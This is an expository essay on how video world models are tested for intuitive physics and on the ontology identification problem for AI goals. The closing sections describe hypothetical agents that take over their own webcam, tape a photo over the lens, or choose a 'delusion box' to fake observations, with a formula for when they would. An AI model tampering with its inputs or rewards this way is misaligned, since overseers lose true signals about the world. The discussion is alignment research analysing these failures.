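Averaging prediction error over the whole picture can produce a right answer for the wrong reason. The disagreement that Xu and Cai found between overall error and local error, on 28.7% of pairs, comes from a small V-JEPA partway through training on video from children's head cameras. The 150 pairs came from a test set called Physical Concepts:

| | Overall error correct | Overall error wrong |
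|---|---|---|
| **Local error correct** | 47 | 24 |
| **Local error wrong** | 19 | 60 |

In one of the 19 pairs that the model got right only when scored by overall error, the impossible video had a lower error than the possible one where the violation happened. Small differences elsewhere in the picture made its average error higher by less than 0.001, so the model passed for reasons unrelated to the event.

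The percentage shouldn't be taken as typical of video models. This model was right on 66 pairs by the overall measure and 71 by the local one, both slightly below the 75 expected from guessing. The two measures agreed about 89% of the time both before training and at the end, when accuracy was still near chance, so their agreement isn't a sign of competence. Measuring locally doesn't reliably improve accuracy. On continuity, it lowered one model's accuracy from about 80% to 54% and raised another's from about 68% to 73%.

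A robot sees only one version of events, so it cannot compare pairs of videos. To notice that something impossible has happened, it needs a threshold above which a prediction error counts as a violation. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* tested such a threshold on V-JEPA 2, using the earlier scenes of a ball falling towards a platform or a hole. With the threshold chosen on separate scenes, the model raised a false alarm on about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

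The same paper found that prediction error also responds to changes that have little to do with physics. When the researchers replaced short stretches of ordinary video with a single repeated frame, the error usually rose, even though a still image is easy to predict. Shifting the colours of an entire clip lowered the error.

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) give a more striking example in *GEOPHYS* of a good score without a concept of an object. They used four image encoders never trained on video. An encoder turns each frame into one list of numbers, and the lists for a whole video trace a path. Impossible events tend to make this path more jagged, so the researchers picked the video with the more jagged path as the impossible one.

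Each of the four encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, slightly more than V-JEPA 2. Using the answer from whichever encoder was most confident gave 93.3%, close to the human score. If the encoders' errors were independent, at least one encoder would be correct on about 98% of pairs, so confidence would have to identify a correct encoder almost every time there was one.

Internò and colleagues state that they don't claim the encoders represent physics. The encoders process each frame separately, so they can't carry information about a ball from one frame to the next. When objects went behind a screen, the signal from one encoder fell to nearly zero, while the corresponding signal in human brain recordings stayed high until the objects reappeared. The method also gives the same result for a video played backwards. Near-human accuracy on IntPhys 2 is therefore possible without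 memory of the hidden object, as long as the impossible event leaves a visible irregularity.

### Facts that surprise scores miss

Models can also contain more information than their scores or outputs show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* examines three video generators that work by removing noise. To see how a generator represents a real video, the study ran the generation process in reverse, from the video back to noise, and recorded the network's internal activity. It then trained linear probes on this activity to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

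Scoring one video at a time on IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes averaged 81% for the best generator and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input did no better than chance, so the generators must compute the information the probes use. In a separate set of simple simulated videos, probes also recovered the starting position of a flying ball almost perfectly.

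A fact can be decoded from a part of a network that has little influence on the output. The researchers added noise to one layer at a time and measured how much less plausible the generated videos became. In the best generator, which has 30 layers, the third to fifth had the most influence, while the probes worked best on the 22nd. The researchers suggest that the network establishes physical structure early, but that this structure becomes easy to decode only in later layers. However, they judged plausibility with their own probes, so the experiment is only partial evidence about what the generator uses.

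Depth matters in other models too. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) finds that physical information is hardest to read in the early layers and easiest in the middle to late ones. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 does better on the IntPhys surprise test when its predictor works from the encoder's middle layers than from its final ones. The final layers may give worse results because they serve the training task of predicting latent states, which doesn't require preserving information about individual objects. If so, some of what the encoder computes about the ball may be lost before it reaches the predictor.

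The most direct way to test whether a model uses a fact is to change the fact inside the model and see what it predicts. Liu and Chen did this with a small recurrent model of two colliding objects. The model's latent state has 192 numbers. They first found which changes in the latent state correspond to changes in an object's velocity. Then they edited the state once, for example to make one object move faster to the right, and let the model predict the next 12 steps on its own.

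Editing only four directions in the 192-dimensional state was enough to make the model's predictions follow the intended new path, including through later collisions. The procedure passed in full on two of three newly trained models. Random edits of the same size and edits aimed at the wrong object didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the predictor uses the velocity information.

Edits to an object's position, however, failed the controls, because wrongly targeted edits could work about as well as the intended ones. This is a problem for a goal about whether the ball is in the box, which depends on position. The task was also much easier than working from camera images, because the model received noisy numerical measurements of each object's position and velocity, and neither object was ever hidden.

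A similar experiment on a video model shows how easy it is to overstate such results. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe on the fifth layer of VideoMAE to tell possible from impossible videos, and it was right about 70% of the time. Alam then added the latent direction that the probe associates with "impossible" to the latent states of other videos. This raised the probability of "impossible" to 1, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 0.

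But Alam measured the effect with the same probe that had supplied the direction. If h is the latent state, w the probe's weights and b a constant, the probe's score is w·h + b. Adding the direction w/‖w‖ with strength a changes the score to

w·(h + a × w/‖w‖) + b = w·h + b + a‖w‖

The probe's score has to rise whether or not VideoMAE uses that direction. Edits to earlier layers also affected the probe's output, so their effects carry forward to the fifth layer. But the experiment didn't test whether the edits change the pixels VideoMAE predicts, so it shows that Alam can control the probe and leaves open whether VideoMAE uses the concept.

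Alam also found that the directions for different physical principles were 76° to 86° apart, and concluded that VideoMAE represents the principles separately. But two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always within a few degrees of 90°, so an angle of 76° suggests some overlap.

### What a goal about a hidden ball needs

Suppose the engineer rewards the output of a "ball in box" probe. While the box is open and the ball is visible, it may be enough that the probe can decode the ball's presence from the model's internal state. Once the lid closes, the model must also retain that information. Otherwise the probe stops detecting the ball and the reward disappears, so the robot would get more reward by leaving the lid open, even if that makes it easier for the ball to get out.

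The predictor also has to use the fact that the ball is in the box. To choose between leaving the closed box alone and tipping it over, the robot needs to predict that tipping could make the ball fall out. If its predictions don't include the ball, both actions look equally good. A separate memory that recorded "ball in box" would not help unless it affected these predictions.

A goal about a hidden object therefore requires all three properties to hold for the same fact in the state that the robot plans with. The evidence for decodability is by far the strongest, but most of it concerns visible objects or whether a video is plausible overall. Liu and Chen's evidence for use comes from a model that never had to remember a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar's retrained predictors come closest to combining the three, but only in simple rendered scenes and a few edited hand clips. They didn't test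 the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot arm, so it is still unclear whether that system loses track of a ball when the lid closes.

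## Does building in objects or physics still help?

A model that loses track of a hidden ball might do better with a built-in representation of objects. We can't learn much about the value of this by comparing the scores of ADEPT, which has such a representation, and V-JEPA, which doesn't, because the two systems differ in so many other ways. A better test is to train two versions of one system on the same data, with and without the built-in representation.

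### PLATO and the flat models

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind, using a system called PLATO. PLATO compresses each object in a frame, up to a maximum of eight, into 16 numbers. A second network, with a separate memory for each object, then predicts the numbers for the next frame. The paper compares PLATO with "flat" models, which describe the whole scene with a single list of numbers. The larger flat model used 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight lists together, and had about four million more adjustable parameters.

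The test covered five physical principles. The researchers made the impossible videos by splicing together pieces of possible ones, so that every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames also occurs in a possible video. A model therefore can't spot an impossible video by looking for a sudden jump between two frames.

| Principle | PLATO | Larger flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
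| Inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | 66% | 49% |

The flat model was at chance on persistence and solidity, the two principles that matter most for a ball in a box. PLATO averaged 75% after training on only 50,000 clips, or about 28 hours of video, which was about the same as with the full 300,000. Without further training, it got 76.5% on ADEPT's videos of an object that ends up on the far side of a wall, the event that ADEPT's handwritten formula missed.

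However, the simulator gave PLATO the exact outline of every object and matched the outlines from frame to frame, while the flat models received only the whole picture. The gap therefore reflects both the object-based design and perfect information about where the objects are. The outlines alone were not enough, since PLATO showed no effect before its predictor was trained.

In preliminary experiments, Piloto and colleagues found a much smaller gap between models with and without built-in objects when the training videos resembled the test videos. They suggest that built-in objects mainly help a model apply what it has learned to unfamiliar events. If so, a model without them might catch up given enough varied video. V-JEPA's high scores on IntPhys fit this suggestion, but the small V-JEPA that Xu and Cai tested on PLATO's test set still scored near chance.

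### Slots without perfect outlines

Slot networks have to find the objects themselves. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this hurts performance on Push-T, a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. DINO-WM, which describes each frame with 196 patches, each represented by 384 numbers, succeeded in 91.3% of attempts. Replacing the patches with slots while keeping the same predictor design reduced success to 60.7%. Switching to a predictor in the style of V-JEPA raised it to 76.0%.

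C-JEPA reached 88.7% by hiding objects during training. The program removes a chosen object's slot from every past frame except the first, which identifies the missing object. The predictor has to infer the object's path from the other slots. For example, if a hand is pushing a hidden ball, the hand's movement reveals roughly where the ball went.

Hiding objects also helped with questions about videos of colliding objects. Accuracy on counterfactual questions, such as whether two objects would still have collided without a third, rose from 47.7% to 68.8%. The best amount to hide depended on the encoder. With a different encoder, hiding two of the seven slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

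The clearest gain from slots was in computation. C-JEPA's predictor works with about 1% as many numbers per frame as DINO-WM's. A transformer compares every vector with itself and every other, so going from 196 vectors to 6 cuts the comparisons within a frame from about 38,000 to 36. On the same graphics processor, planning for 50 attempts took 673 seconds with C-JEPA and 5,763 with DINO-WM. However, a model doesn't need slots to be compact, since LeWorldModel has none and its latent state is even smaller.

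### Do better slots lead to better plans?

In August 2026, Nazirjonov and colleagues examined whether C-JEPA's success came from its slots or from the extra training. They noticed that its encoder, VideoSAUR, produces poor slots, which split objects up and mix them with the background, so they built a world model on another encoder, SlotContrast, which usually gives each object its own slot. They tested it on Push-T and on OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube.

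One experiment tested the effect of slot quality by training a world model on each of several versions of SlotContrast, saved at different points in its training. On Push-T, planning success correlated strongly (0.96) with a standard measure of how well the slots separate objects. This is good evidence that the two are linked, but weaker evidence that better slots cause better planning, because the versions with cleaner slots had also trained for longer and may have improved in other ways. On OGBench-Cube, the benefit levelled off early. The quality score there depends mostly on the large robot arm and hardly at all on the small cube that matters for the task.

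They also varied how many slots they hid during training and whether the model received the agent's measured position. The table gives success rates on Push-T:

| Encoder | Agent's position supplied? | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
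| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

With weaker slots alone, the model succeeded 74.7% of the time. The full C-JEPA recipe, which adds slot hiding and the agent's position to those weaker slots, reached 85.3%, and good slots alone reached 84.7%. Hiding slots helped only the weaker encoder, and only when the model also received the agent's position.

These figures are close to Nam and colleagues' figures, so the two groups disagree more about the explanation than the results. Nam and colleagues credit hiding with teaching the model how objects interact. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model uses the agent's position as a shortcut, because if it were learning about interactions from the images, hiding should also help without the agent's position. The results in the table fit the second explanation better for Push-T, but the table doesn't cover the collision questions, where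 C-JEPA made its largest gains.

### New colours and new shapes

Advocates of slots also expect them to handle change better, because a new carpet shouldn't disrupt a model that represents the ball separately from the floor. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained the slot model, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel on scenes with one fixed appearance, then changed one feature at a time.

When objects on Push-T changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rates and DINO-WM declined moderately, while LeWorldModel collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates. LeWorldModel handled a recoloured cube, but a different floor colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to 48%, the rate random actions achieve on this task.

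Most of the robustness probably comes from the frozen image features that both the slot model and DINO-WM use. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM may come from its newer version of those features (DINOv3 instead of DINOv2) rather than from its slots.

All three models failed when the shapes changed, for example when a square replaced the round agent. A new shape changes how objects push each other, and slots contain no rules about that. A physics engine given the new outline could calculate the contact directly. Dividing the scene into objects is thus a much weaker prior than supplying the laws the objects follow.

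### Where slots made the most difference

Spieler and colleagues tested slots on four tasks with simulated robot arms. Slot-MPC beat DINO-WM on all of them, but that comparison isn't very informative, because Slot-MPC also used a different planner and started each plan from a policy trained on expert demonstrations. The version of Slot-MPC without slots is a fairer comparison:

| Task | With slots | Without slots |
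|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 64% | 62% |
| Pull a lever | 52% | 48% |
| Stack one block on another | 42% | 20% |
| Fit a nut onto a square peg | 22% | 4% |

Slots made almost no difference on the first two tasks but a large difference on the others, which take longer and require the robot to line up two objects. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, so the size of each gap is uncertain. The policy also takes the slots as input, and on stacking it succeeded 36% of the time without any planning. Slots may have helped the robot imitate the demonstrations as much as they helped it predict.

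Slot-MPC took 0.42 seconds per planning step on the button and lever tasks, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM. Part of the difference comes from the planner, since Slot-MPC took 4.2 seconds with a planner that samples many possible plans, as DINO-WM's does.

### A prior that the model satisfies in the wrong way

A model can also satisfy a built-in assumption without learning what its designers intended. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) simulated four objects and three irrelevant variables, each with its own slot. They built in the assumption that an action directly affects only one slot. During training, the irrelevant variables tended to vary with the action. The network did pick a single slot, but that slot held an irrelevant variable in every test case.

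To correct this, they ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the action and once without it, and trained the network on which slot changed first. The network then picked the right object in 99.95% of cases, though they had also changed one other setting and didn't test its effect separately. The built-in assumption fixed how many slots the action could enter, but the network needed different data to learn which one. Resani and Shi make the related point that hiding an object in C-JEPA changes what the predictor receives, but not what happens in the simulated world.

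### Building in symmetry

Designers can build in a symmetry of physics instead of a list of objects. A ball that rolls east across a level floor behaves like one that rolls north, but an ordinary network may have to learn the two cases separately. An equivariant network treats them alike by construction. If f is the network, x is the scene and g is a rotation or a shift, then

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

so rotating the scene rotates the prediction by the same amount.

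Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared transformers with and without this property on simulated scenes of three to ten colliding objects. They trained networks of many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest error that each kind reached with a given amount of computation C, measured in arithmetic operations:

ordinary: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

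Across the tested range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's. By the first formula, an ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to match that. The saving in training time may be much smaller, because two networks with the same number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently.

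Extrapolated to larger scales, the formulas give curves that meet at about 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the curves meet at all.

The equivariant network's advantage was much larger when there was little training data. An ordinary network could close this gap by training for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the same scenes, a technique called data augmentation. This still requires somebody to know that rotation leaves the physics unchanged, but they can put that knowledge into the data instead of the network.

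Both networks also had objects built in. The program averaged each network's predicted movements within each object so that objects kept their shape, which substantially improved performance in preliminary tests. The experiment therefore measures what symmetry adds to a system that already has rigid objects.

### Newer tests on molecules

Researchers have since tested built-in symmetry in networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms, such as a molecule, and the force on each atom. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that its advantage grows with scale. Error again fell as a power of computation, but the exponent was 0.142 for a network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.403 for the best network with it (an equivariant network). Ten times as much computation cut the first network's error by about 28% and the second's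 by about 60%. Penalising the ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent.

However, the best of these networks also represents directions in more detail than the others, so some of its advantage may come from richer features rather than symmetry. Versions of it with still more detail had better exponents, even though they all respect the same symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out standard transformers, which were unstable when scaled up for this task.

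In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a standard transformer only the atoms' types and coordinates, along with overall properties such as charge. With a billion parameters, the transformer was competitive in accuracy with a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. It also learned to give nearby atoms more weight. In early layers, the weight fell off roughly with the square of the distance, as electrical forces do. This shows that a pattern designers usually build in can emerge from training, though it doesn't prove that the transformer calculates forces this way.

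The two results are compatible. A standard transformer may do well where a simpler network without built-in symmetry does badly, and matching one physics-based network at one scale doesn't show which would improve faster with more computation. Some designs build in only part of the physics. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trains an ordinary transformer to behave symmetrically, but still computes forces from the slope of the predicted energy, which builds in energy conservation.

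### The bitter lesson and its critics

The dispute predates these experiments. In the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers made early progress by building in their own knowledge, but general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power later did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering structure rather than the structure they have already discovered.

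Infants start with, or very soon acquire, basic expectations about objects and other people. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) proposed that machines with a similar start would learn from fewer examples and cope better with new situations. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that even AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, relied on built-in rules and a built-in search method. Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that image recognition had succeeded using networks with a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture.

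In his essay, Sutton accepts general assumptions of that last kind, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Their main disagreement is about whether to build in specific content, such as objects and the laws of motion.

Sutton's side has been right about handwritten knowledge. Few recent systems resemble Cyc or ADEPT. In Nam and colleagues' comparison on Push-T, the model with no built-in objects still has the highest success rate. Brehmer and colleagues note that influential work on protein folding found no benefit from equivariance and used data augmentation instead. V-JEPA's results on IntPhys also count against the strongest opposing claim, that objects have to be built in.

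Supporters of built-in structure predicted that it would let systems learn from less data, and direct comparisons, including those of PLATO and of equivariant networks, have supported this. But V-JEPA learned a fair amount from 128 hours of video, repeated many times, so the saving in data may be smaller than Lake and colleagues expected. Supporters also predicted that built-in structure would help systems handle new situations, and this has held only in part. PLATO coped with unfamiliar objects and events, but slots added little or nothing to what pretrained features already provided and failed on new shapes.

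### Data, computing power and task

More data tends to shrink the advantage of a built-in prior if it covers the situations in the test, and this coverage matters more than the amount of data. V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video and still scored near chance on IntPhys 2, but brief training on synthetic scenes with boxes taught its predictor to keep track of a ball in a box. The network had no built-in representation of objects, but people had chosen training scenes in which the ball's persistence mattered.

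Brehmer and colleagues found that as computation grew, the advantage of built-in symmetry stayed about the same for rigid objects and increased for molecules, whereas the bitter lesson suggests it should fade. However, they used at most a millionth of the computation that had gone into the largest language models of the time. The slot experiments didn't vary computing power, so they don't show whether slots would still help in a much larger model.

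The task matters because it determines whether the prior is true. A symmetry that holds exactly never rules out the right answer, so a network that respects it simply has less to learn. A prior that is only roughly true also reduces what the network has to learn, but it leaves an error that more data can't remove, as when the Hamiltonian network models a system with friction.

Even rotational symmetry does not fully hold under gravity, which pulls in only one direction. Brehmer and colleagues handled this by including the direction of gravity in the input, so that it rotates with the rest of the scene. No similar adjustment makes slots exactly right, because a ball can break and water can spill. Whether slots help depends on how often such events occur in the task.

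## What happens to a hand-written goal when its ontology is wrong?

A built-in prior that is only roughly true makes a system's predictions somewhat worse. It can do more damage if the system's goal is written in the same terms, because any mistake about what the world contains then carries over to what the goal refers to. If a robot's ontology has only unbreakable balls, the robot will mispredict what happens when a real ball breaks, and its instruction to keep the ball in the box will no longer clearly refer to anything.

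The ontology identification problem is how to keep a goal pointed at the same things in the world while the system's representation of the world changes. The standard illustration is an imaginary agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. It comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The diamond maximizer

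The amount of diamond in the universe can be defined unusually precisely, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. In graphite, each carbon atom has only three such neighbours. The imaginary agent also has unlimited computing power. If its goal still goes wrong, the reason can't be that human values are vague or that the computer is too slow.

Two difficulties remain. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because physics may one day find something beneath the protons, neutrons and electrons in a carbon atom. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are but not where to find them in the agent's model. The companion tutorial, *Ontology identification*, describes the first difficulty as binding a goal to an unknown territory and the second as binding it to an unknown map. An engineer who tries to locate the ball in an unlabelled latent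 state faces the second difficulty.

### AIXI has nowhere to look for diamonds

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a theoretical agent that learns with almost no assumptions about its surroundings. Each of its hypotheses is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predictions of what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. Before any evidence comes in, shorter programs get more weight:

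weight of program q = 2^(−length of q in bits)

AIXI gives shorter programs more weight at the start, so a program that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI then shifts weight towards programs that predict well and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, although neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

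Suppose the programmers want AIXI to maximize diamond instead of reward. They understand the inputs and outputs of each program AIXI uses to predict its observations, but nothing in between. A program that predicts the camera image well presumably contains some description of the surroundings, which could be in any format. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which a program makes good predictions by simulating a universe where an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what AIXI will observe next. To count the real diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilisation had kept a tally.

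### Goals about what the camera shows

The programmers can read AIXI's observations, so they could write the goal in terms of them. De Blanc calls this a way to sidestep ontological crises, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same even if the agent's beliefs about physics change.

But an agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds can earn its reward without any diamonds. According to Arbital, it would build something that takes control of its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. The robot could likewise cover its lens with a photograph of the ball in the box. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because an agent's builders want changes in the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes.

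In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this argument more formal with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their reasoning. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing and r its average reward per step without the box, where the maximum is 1. Choosing the box is worth at least P, and not choosing it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box when

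P > rP + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the agent takes the box once it is more than 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. But they don't depend on how the agent makes its predictions, so a better world model would not remove the incentive to take the box.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function over its history of actions and percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent receives at one time step. This allows a far wider range of goals. But someone who wants the agent to make diamond would still have to write a function that picks out the histories in which there is probably a lot of it, which requires a model of what causes the percepts.

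### AIXI-atomic and the giant computer

Programmers could instead restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. For example, programmers in 1910 who know about atoms but not the structure of nuclei might build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms, with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles each. Every simulation uses the same format, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects, and it works on every universe the agent can consider.

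To set aside some practical obstacles, the thought experiment assumes that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far and that the agent can calculate its camera image from any simulated universe.

Then the agent observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, which its simple atomic universes don't predict. It can't add protons to its model, because no hypothesis contains them. It could treat each odd result as a special exception, but the list would grow with every experiment. A shorter hypothesis is that an enormous computer made of atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. An ordinary computer can calculate the results of quantum experiments, though slowly, and one program covers all of them. The hypothesis seems silly to a person, but it is probably the simplest one AIXI-atomic has that predicts the results.

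The utility function still works, but it now counts the wrong things. Under this hypothesis, a diamond in a ring is only a pattern in the giant computer's memory, so it doesn't count. The function counts carbon atoms in the outer universe, where the computer is, so AIXI-atomic tries to maximize diamond there. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what behaviour this would lead to, but there is little reason to expect it to produce diamonds in our universe.

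Adding better hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function can't read them. Suppose the agent can also consider quantum universes, but the function returns 0 for all of them because it finds no basic carbon atoms there. To choose between actions a and b, the agent computes

Σ P(w) × [U(w, a) − U(w, b)]

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, P(w) is the probability of a world and U(w, a) is its utility if the agent does a. A world drops out of the sum if its probability is 0, and also if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose that the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe. One action would produce a tonne of diamond there. Another would produce nothing there, but would add one gram in the one-in-a-million case that the universe is made of basic atoms. The agent chooses the gram. Arbital's metaphor is that such an agent cares only about diamonds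 made of fundamental carbon.

### An agent that never gives up its ontology

One objection to calling this a crisis is that AIXI-atomic's hypotheses and goal share one ontology, and nothing in its design lets it adopt another. If that ontology is rich enough, the agent models the strange observations using the parts it already has. If not, its predictions get worse. Either way, its utility function still applies. In de Blanc's cases, by contrast, the agent does move to a new ontology.

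The objection is right about how such an agent works, and a permanent ontology has some value because the goal never becomes undefined and programmers can keep reading the model in the format they chose. But the carbon atoms in the model no longer correspond to carbon atoms in the world, and the goal was useful because they did.

This failure may be harder to notice when the fixed ontology is richer. ADEPT's ontology is poor, so a ball that breaks produces a high surprise score. AIXI-atomic can simulate any computation inside its atomic worlds. After it adopts the giant computer, its predictions are excellent, so testing its world model by prediction error would not reveal the problem.

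The container rules of Davis and colleagues assume that objects last forever, so they could fail in a similar way on a small scale. If the ball splits in two, the rules still imply that Ball1 exists. A robot using these rules might leave the two halves on the floor and search the room for the whole ball, because its goal still refers to a ball that no longer exists.

### Is carbon-14 carbon?

When the agent learns nuclear physics, most people would instead want it to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to go on making diamonds. Attaching the old goal's terms to the new ontology is called rebinding. There was no candidate formula for it when Arbital's article was written.

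Rebinding is more than a technical matter, because the new ontology may contain distinctions that the old one didn't. Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same kinds of chemical bonds. The old model stored both as type 6, so the old utility function gives no basis for choosing between "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" when translating the goal.

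The choice of rule would affect what the agent makes. UKAEA's *Diamonds are forever?* (2024) announced that the British fusion agency and the University of Bristol had built a battery from carbon-14 diamond. The University of Bristol's *Scientists and engineers produce world's first carbon-14 diamond battery* describes a thin film of this radioactive diamond inside a casing of ordinary carbon-12 diamond. The film would count towards the goal under the six-proton rule but not under the stricter one.

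The stricter rule would count a carbon atom only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons, so only about 95% (0.989⁵) of the atoms in a natural diamond would count. An agent with this rule might put a lot of effort into purifying diamonds that jewellers would consider perfect.

Nobody is likely to mind much how this question is answered, but Arbital compares it to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it. Someone who has only met humans and rocks can sort everything into persons and non-persons. Once people describe persons in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, they have to decide how many of those a creature needs, and the rule they use to rebind "person" to the new description determines how much the chimpanzee counts. An agent that does the rebinding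 by itself makes that decision for them.

The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but it has to be able to find the programmers first. If its definition of a programmer is also written in terms of basic carbon atoms, the same problem recurs when the agent most needs help.

### Four ways for a goal to fail

The failures so far are of four kinds, and how likely each one is depends on whether the ontology is fixed or learned.

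| What happens to the goal | Example with the ball | Where it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes undefined | Engineers replace the ball record with particles, and the old rule can't run | An ontology that somebody replaces, or a latent state that changes size |
| It matches nothing | The rule runs, but finds no ball in any state and always returns 0 | A new or learned ontology without the old category |
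| It matches the wrong thing | After further training, the old probe also responds to an empty box | A learned ontology that keeps changing |
| It stays in force inside a false picture | The ball is broken, but the model contains a whole ball hidden somewhere | A fixed ontology |

An undefined goal may be the least harmful, since the program is likely to stop with an error. A goal that matches nothing can also come from a mistake by the designers. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, imagines a medieval programmer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to eradicate them. As the machine learns more, it finds that its efforts have no effect on disease. No category in a modern account of disease corresponds to "witch", so there is nothing to rebind the goal to. The sensible response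 is to return to the programmer's original aim of reducing disease, but the machine can do this only if somebody has told it that aim.

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong ranked the possible effects of an ontological crisis by danger, in a table that Pärnpuu reproduces. He ranked a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of added noise as the most dangerous, because people would find the change hard to detect. The same concern applies to a probe that has drifted after further training, since it may still give the right answer in most of the situations that people check.

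Armstrong's ranking is informal, and one entry seems too optimistic. The entry gives a low danger rating to an agent whose goal has become so scrambled that the agent can't influence it. But the earlier calculation suggests that if the agent has even a tiny chance of influencing the goal, it will act on that chance and may use a lot of resources to do so.

### Searching the learned model for the goal

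Hibbard proposed a way to give an agent with a learned ontology a goal about the world. Designers who know an environment completely, as with chess, can write both the model and the goal by hand. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a goal in terms of a model. Designers know the physical world only partly, so Hibbard suggested that they write a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and let the agent search its learned model for something that matches.

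The agent first explores and finds the most probable model q of its history h, which is the one that maximizes

P(h | q) × prior probability of q

It then matches the specification to part of that model and computes utility from the matched part, averaging over whatever it remains uncertain about.

Hibbard's main example is an environment with three on/off variables, s, r and v, of which the agent can observe s and v. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". Its observations usually repeat in a seven-step cycle. Two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent has to add a third variable to its model. The specification matches this added variable, so the goal refers to something the agent has never observed, and the designers didn't have to point to its place in the model.

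The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it set its own readings of s and v to any values. It has no reason to use it, because the hidden variable r always equals the value s had one step earlier, so an agent that watches s can guess r correctly every time. If the agent blocks its view, it has to predict s instead. At each step there is a 1% chance that s departs from its usual pattern, so the guesses gradually become no better than coin tosses. A robot with this kind of goal would have a reason to keep its lens clear, because a photograph taped over the lens would give it no information about the ball.

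This is an improvement on goals about percepts, although Hibbard shows it only for two small examples. It also depends on the environment being somewhat unpredictable, because Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from continuing to observe.

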